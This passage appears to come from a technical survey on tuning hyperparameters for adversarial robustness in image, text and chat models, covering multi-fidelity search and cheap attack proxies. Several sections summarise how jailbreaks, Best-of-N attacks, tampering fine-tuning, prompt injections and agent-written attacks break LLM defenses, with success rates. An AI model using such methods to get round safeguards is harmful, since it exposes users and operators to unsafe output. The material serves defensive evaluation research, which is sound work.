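The most detailed study of the compute required is *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, in which Mendes, Romano and Garlan tested every combination of settings in a grid. They used three image classifiers of different sizes, trained on ImageNet, photographs of house numbers, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Counting different training lengths and attack strengths separately, they tested 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 GPU hours, an average of 2.6 hours each.

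The researchers usually trained their models in two phases, first standard and then adversarial. Both phases have a learning rate, a momentum and a batch size, and the researchers asked whether each phase needs its own values. With two options per setting, there are 2³ = 8 combinations if the phases share values and 2⁶ = 64 if they don't. The other settings have 40 combinations: two PGD step sizes, five ways to divide the training between the phases, and four shares of attacked examples per batch. Tuning the phases separately therefore enlarges the search space from 320 to 2,560 configurations.

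The best configuration in the larger space improved on the best in the smaller one by 9% when the gowas to reduce clean error, and by 5% when the goal was to reduce adversarial error. These figures are geometric means across models and attack strengths. They are relative reductions, so an adversarial error of 60% would fall to 57%.

The paper's headline figures, reductions of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in adversarial error, come from a different comparison. Mendes and colleagues fixed the standard-training settings at each possible value in turn, including bad ones, measured how much it helped to choose new settings for the adversarial phase, and reported the largest gains.

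The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a learning rate of 0.1 in both phases gives an error of 50%, and lowering it to 0.01 in only the adversarial phase cuts the error to 10%, an 80% reduction. But if a rate of 0.01 in both phases gives an error of 11%, a search with shared settings would have found that configuration, and separate tuning lowers that 11% error by only 9%.

Even the smaller averages may slightly overstate the gains. The larger space contains every configuration in the smaller one, so its best recorded score cannot be worse, and with eight times as many scores, it is more likely to include one that is good by chance. In the cases with the largest gains, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. An engineer who can run only a few dozen trials could start from that pattern and separately tune only the adversarial phase's learning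 rate, which adds one dimension to the search instead of three.

### Dropping weak configurations early

A full trial is wasteful if a short one can show that a configuration is poor. Multi-fidelity search runs many short trials and reserves full ones for the configurations that look promising. A trial's fidelity is how close it comes to a full trial, for example in the number of epochs or the share of the training data used.

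Successive halving is the simplest version:

1. Draw a set of configurations at random.
2. Train each one for a short time and score it.
3. Keep the best third and discard the rest.
4. Give the survivors three times as much training and return to step 3, until one is left.

Successive halving often keeps a third or a quarter of the configurations after each round, rather than half. If it keeps a third, a search that starts by training 81 configurations for 1 epoch each then trains 27 for 3 epochs, 9 for 9 epochs, 3 for 27 epochs and 1 for 81 epochs. Each round uses 81 epochs, so the total is 405, the same as training five configurations for the full 81 epochs.

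The method fails if good configurations start slowly. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Hyperband* that two configurations can be told apart once each early score is certain to differ from its own final score by less than half the gap between the two final scores. If two models will end at 40% and 46% adversarial accuracy, their early scores must be within 3 points of those values. Accuracy measured by attacking 100 texts has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so even when fully trained, these two models would often be ranked in the wrong order.

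An engineer rarely knows in advance how soon the scores settle. Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting points, which Li and colleagues call brackets. Their example allows up to 81 epochs per configuration:

| Bracket | Configurations at the start | Epochs each in the first round | Configurations trained in full | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
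| Most aggressive | 81 | 1 | 1 | 405 |
| | 27 | 3 | 1 | 324 |
| | 9 | 9 | 1 | 243 |
| | 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| No early stopping | 5 | 81 | 5 | 405 |

Hyperband tries 128 configurations with the compute of 21 full trainings, assuming every round trains from scratch. If early scores are misleading, the last bracket still provides an ordinary random search.

When Li and colleagues tuned for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as the Bayesian methods they compared it with. On a dataset of house numbers, Bayesian optimization was competitive, and a version with early stopping did better than Hyperband. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with evolutionary search, points out that Hyperband's main weakness is drawing configurations at random without learning from earlier ones, so it can fall behind in long searches.

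Fine-tuned text models leave less room for early stopping. BERT is typically fine-tuned for about five epochs, so keeping a third of the configurations after each round allows only two rounds if the first lasts at least one epoch. Counting updates instead of epochs allows finer steps. However, a configuration with a low learning rate or large batches may have learned very little after a few hundred updates, so the first cut would remove it even if it would have become robust with more training.

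### Choosing the fidelity along with the configuration

Hyperband follows a fixed schedule. *Practical Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Wu, Toscano-Palmerin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the trace-aware knowledge gradient (taKG), which chooses both the next configuration and how thoroughly to test it (the fidelity). It fits one Gaussian process to the error as a function of configuration and fidelity, so a short trial also changes the predictions for full ones. A second Gaussian process predicts the logarithm of the compute each trial uses.

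Expected improvement is a poor fit for this choice, because nobody will deploy the half-trained model from a cheap trial. Such a trial is useful only for what it reveals about full training. taKG therefore extends the knowledge gradient and divides the value of the information by its price:

$$\text{taKG}(x,\mathcal{S}) = \frac{L(\varnothing) - L(x,\mathcal{S})}{\text{cost}(x,\max\mathcal{S})}$$

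Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of fidelities at which the trial records a score, and $\max\mathcal{S}$ is the highest of them. $L(\varnothing)$ is the expected error of the final choice if the search stopped now, and $L(x,\mathcal{S})$ is the expected error after the new scores are recorded. Suppose a full trial takes 60 minutes and should lower the final error by 1.2 points, while a short one takes 10 minutes and should lower it by 0.5. That is 0.02 points per minute for the full trial and 0.05 for the short one, so taKG selects the short one.

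A model trained for 16 epochs can also be scored at earlier epochs. Wu and colleagues call these intermediate scores the trace, and taKG can use them. In their experiments, taKG kept two or three scores per trial. It can also resume training from a saved model, so extending a run from 4 epochs to 16 requires only 12 more.

These intermediate scores take almost no compute for clean accuracy, but measuring adversarial accuracy requires a separate attack on each saved model, at 84,500 queries per attack in the example above. An engineer would have to include these attacks in the denominator, and might attack only one intermediate model per trial.

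Dividing a trial's estimated value by the compute it uses can lead the search to waste its budget at very low fidelities. Scoring an untrained model takes almost no compute, so even a tiny estimated value can give it the best ratio. Other methods add a fixed amount to every trial's compute, but that amount then needs tuning. Wu and colleagues instead calculate a trial's value as if the search already had the scores at zero fidelity, so the value includes only what the trial adds to those scores.

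### Weaker attacks during training

Mendes and colleagues' image experiments used adversarial training with 20 PGD steps as the full-fidelity version. They proposed using fewer steps for lower-fidelity evaluations, down to a single step, which takes the same compute as FGSM. Using fewer steps reduces the compute needed to create adversarial training examples, which lowers the training term in the formula.

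On the ImageNet model, training time fell by a median of 28% with 10 attack steps, 42% with 5 and 54% with FGSM. The savings are smaller than the cut in steps because many configurations used attacked images for only part of training.

For the method to help, configurations that do well with the weak training attack should also do well with the strong one. On ImageNet, the errors from weak and full training correlated above 95%, even with FGSM. On the other two datasets, 5 and 10 steps always gave correlations above 80%, and usually above 90%. FGSM was less reliable on house numbers, with correlations of around 70% at the smaller attack limit and as low as 53% at the larger one. Training with FGSM can suddenly stop working against stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting, and a configuration that fails this way may still do well with 20 steps.

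Mendes and colleagues then let taKG choose both the number of epochs and the number of PGD steps, and had it minimize the average of clean and adversarial error. They replayed each search from their recorded results, with 20 random seeds. The table shows this version's speedup over each competing method in reaching that method's final result.

| Model | taKG with epochs alone | Hyperband | Plain Bayesian optimization |
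|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 | 1.97 | 2.45 |

On CIFAR-10, it matched taKG with epochs alone in about 22 hours instead of 32. Plain Bayesian optimization used expected improvement and ran only full trials.

The largest speedup came on house numbers, where FGSM results correlated least with those from full training, so a high correlation is not all that matters. The surrogate can learn how much a low-compute trial reveals and use more steps where necessary, whereas a fixed schedule would give every low-compute score the same weight. Reducing PGD steps alone worked worse than reducing epochs alone, so it supplements shorter training rather than replacing it.

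The same shortcut is available for text models that train on perturbed embeddings. However, in Li, Xu and colleagues' stronger version of FreeLB, the step size was fixed and nothing else limited the total change, so the number of steps determined how far the attack could move an embedding. Robustness on news articles peaked at 30 steps, while clean accuracy peaked at 5. Cutting the steps from 30 to 5 in such a setup tests a weaker defense instead of approximating the original one. Tying the step size to the number of steps, as suggested earlier for the search space, avoids this problem.

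### Cheaper attacks on text classifiers

The other part of the formula is the test attack. For word substitution, an engineer can limit the queries, attack fewer texts or reuse adversarial examples made earlier. Each of these can misrank configurations, for a different reason.

Limiting the number of queries shortens the search but raises the model's robustness score, especially for models that take many queries to break. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) notes that there was no established protocol for this limit, and sets no limit. Li, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word, or about 10,400 for an average long film review, which is enough for most attacks to finish.

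Their results suggest that a tight query limit could make a weaker defense look stronger. On those reviews, FreeLB had an adversarial accuracy of 29.4%, and attacking it took 605 queries per text. RanMASK, which averages predictions over copies of the text with random words hidden, had an accuracy of only 22.0%, but attacking it took 1,493 queries. With a limit of 600, many attacks on RanMASK would stop too soon, and it could easily score higher than FreeLB. A limit is safer when all the configurations use the same kind of defense.

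Testing each configuration on a smaller random sample of texts saves compute, but it makes the score noisier, though without favoring any type of model. Suppose two configurations have true adversarial accuracies of 40% and 45%. With separate samples of 50 texts, the worse one would score higher about 31% of the time, compared with about 5% with 500 texts. Using the same texts for both usually reduces this risk.

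Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, used this shortcut for image models. They scored most candidates on part of the validation set and trained a surrogate on scores from the whole set to help guide the search. Instead of training each candidate separately, they adversarially trained one large network that contained all the candidates and copied each candidate's weights from it. They acknowledge that scores obtained with copied weights may not rank architectures reliably.

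An engineer can also apply successive halving to the attack alone. After training all 40 configurations, the engineer attacks each on 50 texts, then the best 13 on another 100 and the best 4 on another 350. At 169 queries per text, that takes about 794,000 queries, less than a quarter of the original 3.38 million, and the last four configurations are still tested on all 500 texts. In a Bayesian search, where scores arrive one at a time, the surrogate should give less weight to scores from fewer texts, because the noise variance of a score from 50 texts is about ten times that of a score from 500.

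**Stored adversarial examples.** The option that takes the least compute is to attack one model, save the successful adversarial examples and test every later configuration on them. Each text then takes one query instead of 169. But the examples exploit the mistakes of the model they were made for, and another model may make different ones. Guo and colleagues tested two small models on examples that had fooled BERT. AdaBERT classified 53.7% of them correctly and PKD 56.4%, but under direct attack their accuracies were 7.1% and 6.2%. The stored examples made both models look far too robust and ranked PKD above AdaBERT. Direct attack ranked AdaBERT higher, although that gap is small enough to be chance.

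Stored examples can still save queries without replacing the direct attack. If a stored example fools the new model and obeys the same rules as the attack, the direct attack can skip that text. About 44% of the examples made for BERT also fooled PKD. The saving in queries would probably be smaller than that, because texts that are easy to attack tend to need few queries anyway.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well any of these shortcuts ranks text classifiers by their robustness to word substitution. An engineer can check a shortcut before relying on it by running both it and the full attack on the first ten or so configurations, although ten scores will reveal only a serious mismatch between the two rankings.

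### Cheap tests for chat models

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quick attacks predict the results of slow ones on 33 open chat models. The slow test used six jailbreak methods to produce 727 versions of each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a success if any version worked. It took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 GPU, or 144 hours per model, so a search with 40 trials would take about 5,800 GPU hours for the attacks alone.

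The quickest test, sending the harmful request unchanged, took about one second. Across model families, its success rate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that of the full set of attacks. The other two quick tests, starting the model's reply with the opening words of a compliant answer and perturbing the embeddings, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90.

Plain requests rank models well but are a poor measure of how vulnerable each one is, because they usually succeeded less than 5% of the time. They also need at least 50 prompts. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a test with 40 prompts has a 67% chance of recording no successes, and models with no successes tie at zero. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to 5%. For smaller samples, perturbing the embeddings ranked models better and took only about five seconds per prompt.

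Beyer and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles a hyperparameter search. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful replies, and varied the number of training steps from 1 to 300. Scores on the quick tests generally rose and fell with scores on the full test, so the quick tests could have helped choose the number of steps.

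A search over other settings may still find configurations that refuse plain harmful requests but don't resist jailbreaks. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, weight averaging produced far fewer unsafe answers to plain requests than their best ordinary settings did, but more jailbreaks succeeded. A search scored on plain requests would have picked the model that was easier to jailbreak.

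Repeated attacks such as Best-of-N add another expense. Testing 159 requests with 1,000 attempts each takes 159,000 replies per model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller number of attempts. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, the estimate for a larger number $N$ is

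$$\hat{A}_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from fitting the distribution to the number of successes for each request. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 attempts missed the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimated each request's chance of success separately, missed by 12.04. It assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts, even though a request with a 0.3% chance per attempt has a 74% chance of failing every time in 100 attempts and only a 5% chance of failing every time in 1,000.

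Testing with a single attempt can also lead to choosing the wrong attack for the search. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals succeeded less often than a trained attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. Feng and colleagues also found that cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. That may be accurate enough to discard weak configurations but not to tell the best ones apart.

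A cheaper judge would lower the cost of scoring each reply, but it may change the ranking of configurations. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same replies from two open models. In one comparison, which model appeared more robust depended on the judge and on the score that counted as harmful. If a search uses a cheap judge, the engineer should have the final judge rescore the saved replies of the leading configurations, which requires no new training or attacks.

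## Whether the gains hold against new attacks

Engineers usually score every configuration with one attack at fixed settings to limit the compute each trial needs. An attacker may use a different attack or different settings against the finished model, so the improvement measured during the search may shrink or vanish in use. Three separate tests measure how much of it remains.

The mildest test is to run the attack used for scoring during the search on new inputs. If the gain disappears, it was luck or depended on particular texts. A harder test also strengthens the attack, by allowing it more queries or training steps or by retuning its settings for the chosen model. If the gain disappears only under the stronger attack, the configuration had slowed the attack down or made its default settings less effective. A third test uses a different kind of attack, such as jailbreaks when the search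 used plain harmful requests. A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, the overconfident text classifiers described earlier would do well on new inputs but badly against an attacker who recalibrated them.

One can express the result of any of these tests as the share of the gain that remains:

$$R = \frac{\text{improvement over the default settings in the new test}}{\text{improvement over the default settings in the search}}$$

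An $R$ of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative value means the chosen settings did worse than the defaults. Kim and colleagues reduced unsafe answers to plain requests by using better fine-tuning settings, and they also tested the same models with jailbreaks. $R$ was 0.76 for Llama-2-7B, 0.46 for Phi-3-3B and 0.33 for Qwen2.5-3B. Some of the gain carried over in all three models, but the comparison is rough because jailbreaks succeeded far more often than plain requests to begin with.

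The table shows which test each of several studies ran.

| Study | Models and search method | Test of the chosen settings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Text classifiers, evolutionary search | Search attack only | No evidence about other attacks |
| Abdulkadir | Safeguards for a chat model, Bayesian optimization | Larger prompt sets, so partly new inputs | Close to the best of a full grid |
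| Mein and colleagues | Text classifiers, random search | Fresh attacks as well as stored examples (stronger version) | 31.6% adversarial accuracy, compared with 80.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Chat models, settings varied by hand | Jailbreaks as well as plain requests (different kind) | A third to three-quarters of the gain remained |
| Hossain and colleagues | Open-weight language models, Bayesian optimization | Retuned and stronger fine-tuning attacks | The gain disappeared at full strength |
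| *Tuning for Two Adversaries* | Image classifiers, evolutionary search | Two kinds of attack, both used in the search | Settings that helped against one often hurt against the other |

### Tuned defenses against a stronger version of the attack

The most direct evidence comes from TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues used Bayesian optimization for both attack and defense. They first tested nine tampering attacks on the 21 open-weight models mentioned earlier, which have up to 8 billion parameters. For eight of the attacks, they ran 40 Optuna trials on each model. They used published settings for the ninth, which perturbs a model's internal representations while it runs, because it took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack.

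Each trial tampered with the model, scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1, and tested it on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Optuna maximized harmfulness alone. Afterwards the researchers discarded every trial that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without that limit, the search can pick a model that complies with everything but is too damaged to be much use. For Qwen3-8B, the most harmful full fine-tuning run reduced the MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

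Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. One, CRL, had an average harmfulness of 0.85 under malicious tampering, the same as the original model. Another, TAR, lowered the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original.

Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defenses themselves at their published settings. Some had worked in a preliminary check against a single fine-tuning attack, where CTRL reduced harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.37 on one Llama model and Booster reduced it from 0.18 to 0.03 on an older one. Under the tuned attacks, average harmfulness with CTRL was at least 0.70 on two other Llama models, and with Booster it was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The check and the full test used different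 models, so the attack may not explain the whole change.

#### Tuning the defense as well

The published settings might have been at fault, so the researchers tuned two of the defenses. Booster adds a term to the training loss that limits how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would achieve. TAR-V is a version of TAR, which simulates tampering during training. For each of three models, the procedure was:

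1. Define a weakened fine-tuning attack, with a short training run and only a small share of harmful examples. Run 40 Optuna trials on the undefended model to find this attack's best settings.
2. Fix those settings and run 30 Optuna trials on the defense. Each trial trains a defended model, attacks it and records the harmfulness of its replies.
3. Take the defended model with the lowest harmfulness, and tune both the weakened attack and the full-strength attack again on that model.

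The search covered 12 settings for Booster and nine for TAR-V, which is a lot for 30 trials. It still reduced harmfulness under the weakened attack:

| Defense and model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Hossain and colleagues present these as gains from tuning, so the "before" figures are most likely for the defenses at default settings. Their wording could also refer to the undefended models, in which case the drop includes the effects of both the defense and its tuning.

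The low score of 0.07 does not depend on one particular choice of attack settings, because step 3 let the attacker tune again within the same limits on training length and harmful data. Without those limits, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every defense, tuned or not. Undefended Qwen3-8B scored 0.81 and undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.83 in the same study's fine-tuning tests, so $R$ was about zero without the limits.

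The value of the weaker result depends on who controls the fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can cap the length of training and filter the data, so a defense that works within those limits may still be useful. Anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the limits. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of tampering defenses that found the same gap between designers' and outsiders' tests. Papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

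The experiment does not rule out that some settings of Booster could resist the full attack, since the search never scored configurations against it. But tuning against the full attack directly might not help much. If nearly every configuration scores above 0.8, the scores differ mostly by noise and the surrogate has little to learn from. An engineer could instead start with the weakened attack and strengthen it each time some configuration resists.

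Regardless of the attacker, the tuned defense reduced capability less than the default one in five of the six combinations of defense and model. Booster, for example, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after. This was a side effect, since the search minimized only harmfulness. Adding capability as a second objective might reduce the loss further.

### A learning rate that helps against one attack and hurts against another

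In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame compared two kinds of attack on image classifiers trained without adversarial examples. In a transferred attack, the attacker makes adversarial images using other models (ten in this study) and sends them to the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker tries changes on the target itself and keeps those that help (with up to 500 queries per image in this study).

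The researchers varied one training setting at a time. The table shows how the learning rate affected accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 for a single network and for a group of three networks that average their outputs. Each network in the group trained on a separate part of the data.

| Learning rate | One network: clean | Transferred | Query-based | Three networks: clean | Transferred | Query-based |
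|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | 75 | 62 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 | 90 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 2 | 44 |

The paper reports that a lower learning rate gives gains of up to 64% against transferred attacks and a higher one gives gains of up to 28% against query-based attacks. These are percentage points, and they match the results for the group of three (66 minus 2, and 48 minus 20). Measured from the default rate, the larger gain is 59 points, and clean accuracy falls by 9 points.

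Some of the gain against query-based attacks comes from higher clean accuracy, because only answers that were correct before the attack can stay correct under it. But at a rate of 0.0001 the group kept only 27% of its correct answers under the query-based attack, compared with 52% at the default, so most of the gain has another cause. On ImageNet too, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered accuracy under transferred attacks from 20% to 11% but raised it under query-based attacks from 12% to 34%.

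#### The smoothness argument

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to the model's smoothness, which is how slowly the gradient of its loss changes with the input. They measure smoothness with $\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother model.

A high learning rate tends to produce smooth models. Large updates move the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss, so training usually ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Earlier work found that such models also tend to respond smoothly to changes in the input. When Zimmer and Karame lowered the learning rate, $\sigma$ rose, as expected.

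Smoothness helps against queries because the attacker has to change the input more. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the label, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original input. The smallest successful change $\delta$ then satisfies

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

For instance, with $c=1$ and a gradient of length 10, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.08 if $\sigma$ is 10, but the guarantee falls to 0.05 if $\sigma$ is 25.

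A transferred attack relies on the target's loss rising in the same direction as the loss of the models used to make the examples. Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of a network trained at the default learning rate with those of networks trained at other rates. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 at high rates and approached zero at the lowest, so a direction that fooled one network had little effect on the other.

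Their formal argument is weaker than these measurements. They derive an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial example transfers, and the target model contributes this term:

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $L_{\min}$ is its smallest loss on any wrong label, $B$ limits the size of its gradient, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and $S$ is the greatest similarity between the two models' gradients. Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. But with everything else fixed, a larger $\sigma$ shrinks the denominator and raises the bound, so the bound can fall only if $S$ drops enough to outweigh this. The measured gradients are therefore better evidence for their explanation than the bound is.

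#### The compromise settings

Zimmer and Karame then looked for settings that work against both attacks. They used NSGA-II, an evolutionary method, to try 100 configurations for each setup. One objective was clean accuracy and the other was the lower of the two adversarial accuracies. They chose the most robust configurations whose clean accuracy was no more than about 5 points below that of a single network.

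| Setup | Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | Clean | Transferred | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.129 | 0.000021 | 1,024 | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks, each trained on all the data | 0.145 | 0.00011 | 1,024 | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks, separate data | 0.0017 | 0.0050 | 32 | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three networks, separate and uneven data | 0.052 | 0.0000026 | 32 | 90% | 51% | 47% |

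The search adjusted other settings along with the learning rate. For one network, it kept the learning rate slightly above the default of 0.1, but raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and cut weight decay to about a twenty-fourth of its default. The five-network setup has almost the opposite values. In all four setups, the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay is lower than at the default settings by a factor of between 3 and 370. Zimmer and Karame cite work linking this product to how strongly training smooths a model. Copying only the learning rate from one of these setups could easily produce a worse model.

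The single network's gain is almost entirely against transferred attacks. Under the query-based attack, the default configuration's accuracy varied across four of the paper's experiments (26%, 28%, 29% and 34%), even though each figure is an average of three runs, and a result of 30% is within that range. The search also used the same two attacks as the final table, so nobody knows how these settings would do against a third. Adversarial training was much stronger against both, with 69% and 68% for one network at nearly the same clean accuracy, though it took far more computing.

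Guo and colleagues saw no correlation between text classifiers' robustness to direct attacks and to transferred attacks, though they give no figure. The text evidence suggests that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, whereas the image evidence shows one falling as the other rises. In either case, a search that uses only one kind of attack reveals little about robustness to the other.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

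A held-out attack from a public library is still a fixed program, but a determined attacker would study the defense and adapt the attack to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses for language models this way. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email. The researchers adapted attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

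One of the 12 defenses, RPO, closely resembles a hyperparameter search, though none of the 12 was produced by one. RPO optimizes the wording of a protective prompt against a collection of attacks, much as a hyperparameter search optimizes training settings against the attack used during the search. Two adaptive attacks succeeded against RPO 96% and 98% of the time. Three other defenses trained the model on adversarial examples. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

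Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image models, where training on a fixed set of adversarial examples also failed against new ones. Only adversarial training that creates new attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. A search with a fixed attack has the same weakness, even if each trial uses proper adversarial training, because the attack used to compare the resulting models never adapts to them.

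The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Their results show that the defenses can be broken, but not how much more effort an attacker needs to break them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured that effort in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on adversarial examples in rounds, then calculated how much computing power an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate.

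On a spam-filtering task, more adversarial training increased the computing an attacker needed, but less than proportionally. If the attacker's computing had to grow with the square root of the defender's, for example, doubling the defender's would raise the attacker's by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled would come out ahead. Howe and colleagues found an advantage for the attacker at every model size they tested, though it was smaller for larger models. Larger models' robustness also often transferred better to a new type of threat. Gains from adversarial training can thus partly hold against stronger attacks and different ones, and gains from a search that tunes such training may too. Nobody appears to have measured this for a text classifier tuned with Bayesian optimization.

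#### Automated attackers

Adapting an attack used to take an expert's time. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that do it automatically. An agent reads a library of existing attacks and their results, writes a new variant, tests it and tries again. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 existing attacks with Optuna, using 100 trials for each. In both cases, the attack had to make a model output a given random string, and its score was a loss that measures how far it was from doing so.

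The best attack written by an agent reached a loss about ten times lower than the best one tuned with Optuna. The Optuna-tuned attacks also overfitted, as their loss kept falling on the five strings used for tuning but stopped improving on new ones. On a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the best agent-written attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best Optuna-tuned attack, although the agent had developed its attack on other models and for another task.

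Retuning an attack's numerical settings gives a defender a useful but limited test, because an attacker can also change the algorithm. *Claudini* attributes most of the agents' progress to recombining parts of known attacks and adjusting settings. An engineer who tunes an attack should also check it on inputs not used for the tuning, since an overfitted attack makes the defense look stronger than it is.

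People still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's participants together succeeded in every case. Surviving every automated attack is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a defense is robust.

### Would tuning against several attacks be enough?

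An engineer could score each configuration on several attacks and use the worst result. This helps when defending against one known attack weakens the defense against another. In Zimmer and Karame's search, it raised a single network's accuracy under transferred attacks from zero to 51% without making the network more vulnerable to query-based attacks. The score still covers only the attacks on the list, and adding more may not add much variety. Raina and colleagues found that overconfidence inflated text classifiers' scores under all four attacks they tried, because all four relied on the model's confidence. A configuration can therefore score well against several such attacks because they share one weakness.

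Building a defense against a varied list of attacks isn't a full answer either. The three trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke used adversarial examples from a mix of handwritten rules and optimization, and RPO used several automated attacks. In each case, the attacker came afterwards and could look for attacks the list had left out.

Extra attacks also reduce the number of trials. In the earlier example of a BERT classifier without adversarial training, training the model and running one attack take about the same amount of computing. Using three such attacks instead of one roughly doubles the computing per trial, so enough computing for 40 trials now covers only about 20. Worst-case scoring saves some of this computing by skipping inputs on which an earlier attack has succeeded.

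Retuning the attack for every configuration would better match an adaptive attacker, but in TamperBench it would have required 40 attack trials for each of the 30 defense trials, or 1,200 attacks for each combination of defense and model instead of 30. The search could use fewer attacks by retuning only on the leading configuration after every ten trials, adding the new version to the list of attacks, and rescoring the other leading configurations with it. This brings the search closer to the min-max problem behind adversarial training. Rescoring those few configurations could change their ranking, and the surrogate would have to treat scores from different versions of the list as different measurements.

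An engineer can test whether tuning against several attacks protects against a new one by leaving out one kind of attack at a time. With word substitutions, misspellings and whole-sentence rewrites, for example, the engineer would choose a configuration using two of the three and test it on the third, then repeat this for the other two pairs. Random search needs only one set of trained models for all three tests, because its choice of configurations doesn't depend on the scores. The engineer can run every attack on each model and work out which configuration each pair would have selected. Bayesian search uses the scores to choose which configurations to try, so an exact answer would take three separate searches.

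### A procedure for testing the chosen configuration

The following procedure combines the three tests with a comparison against random search:

1. Before the search, divide the labeled inputs into three sets: one for the search, one for choosing among the finalists and one for the final test. Hold out at least one kind of attack. If the search uses word substitutions, the held-out attacks could include misspellings, sentence rewrites and examples transferred from another model.
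2. Run the Bayesian search and a random search over the same ranges with the same search attack. Give both the same total computing time, including the time spent choosing configurations.
3. Retrain the best few configurations from each search with new random seeds and compare them on the second set of inputs. Choose one configuration from each search, and keep the default settings as a third competitor.
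4. Train all three with at least five further seeds. Run the search attack on the final set of inputs.
5. Retune the search attack separately for each of the three configurations, with higher limits on queries or steps. Use the second set of inputs for the tuning and the final set for the score.
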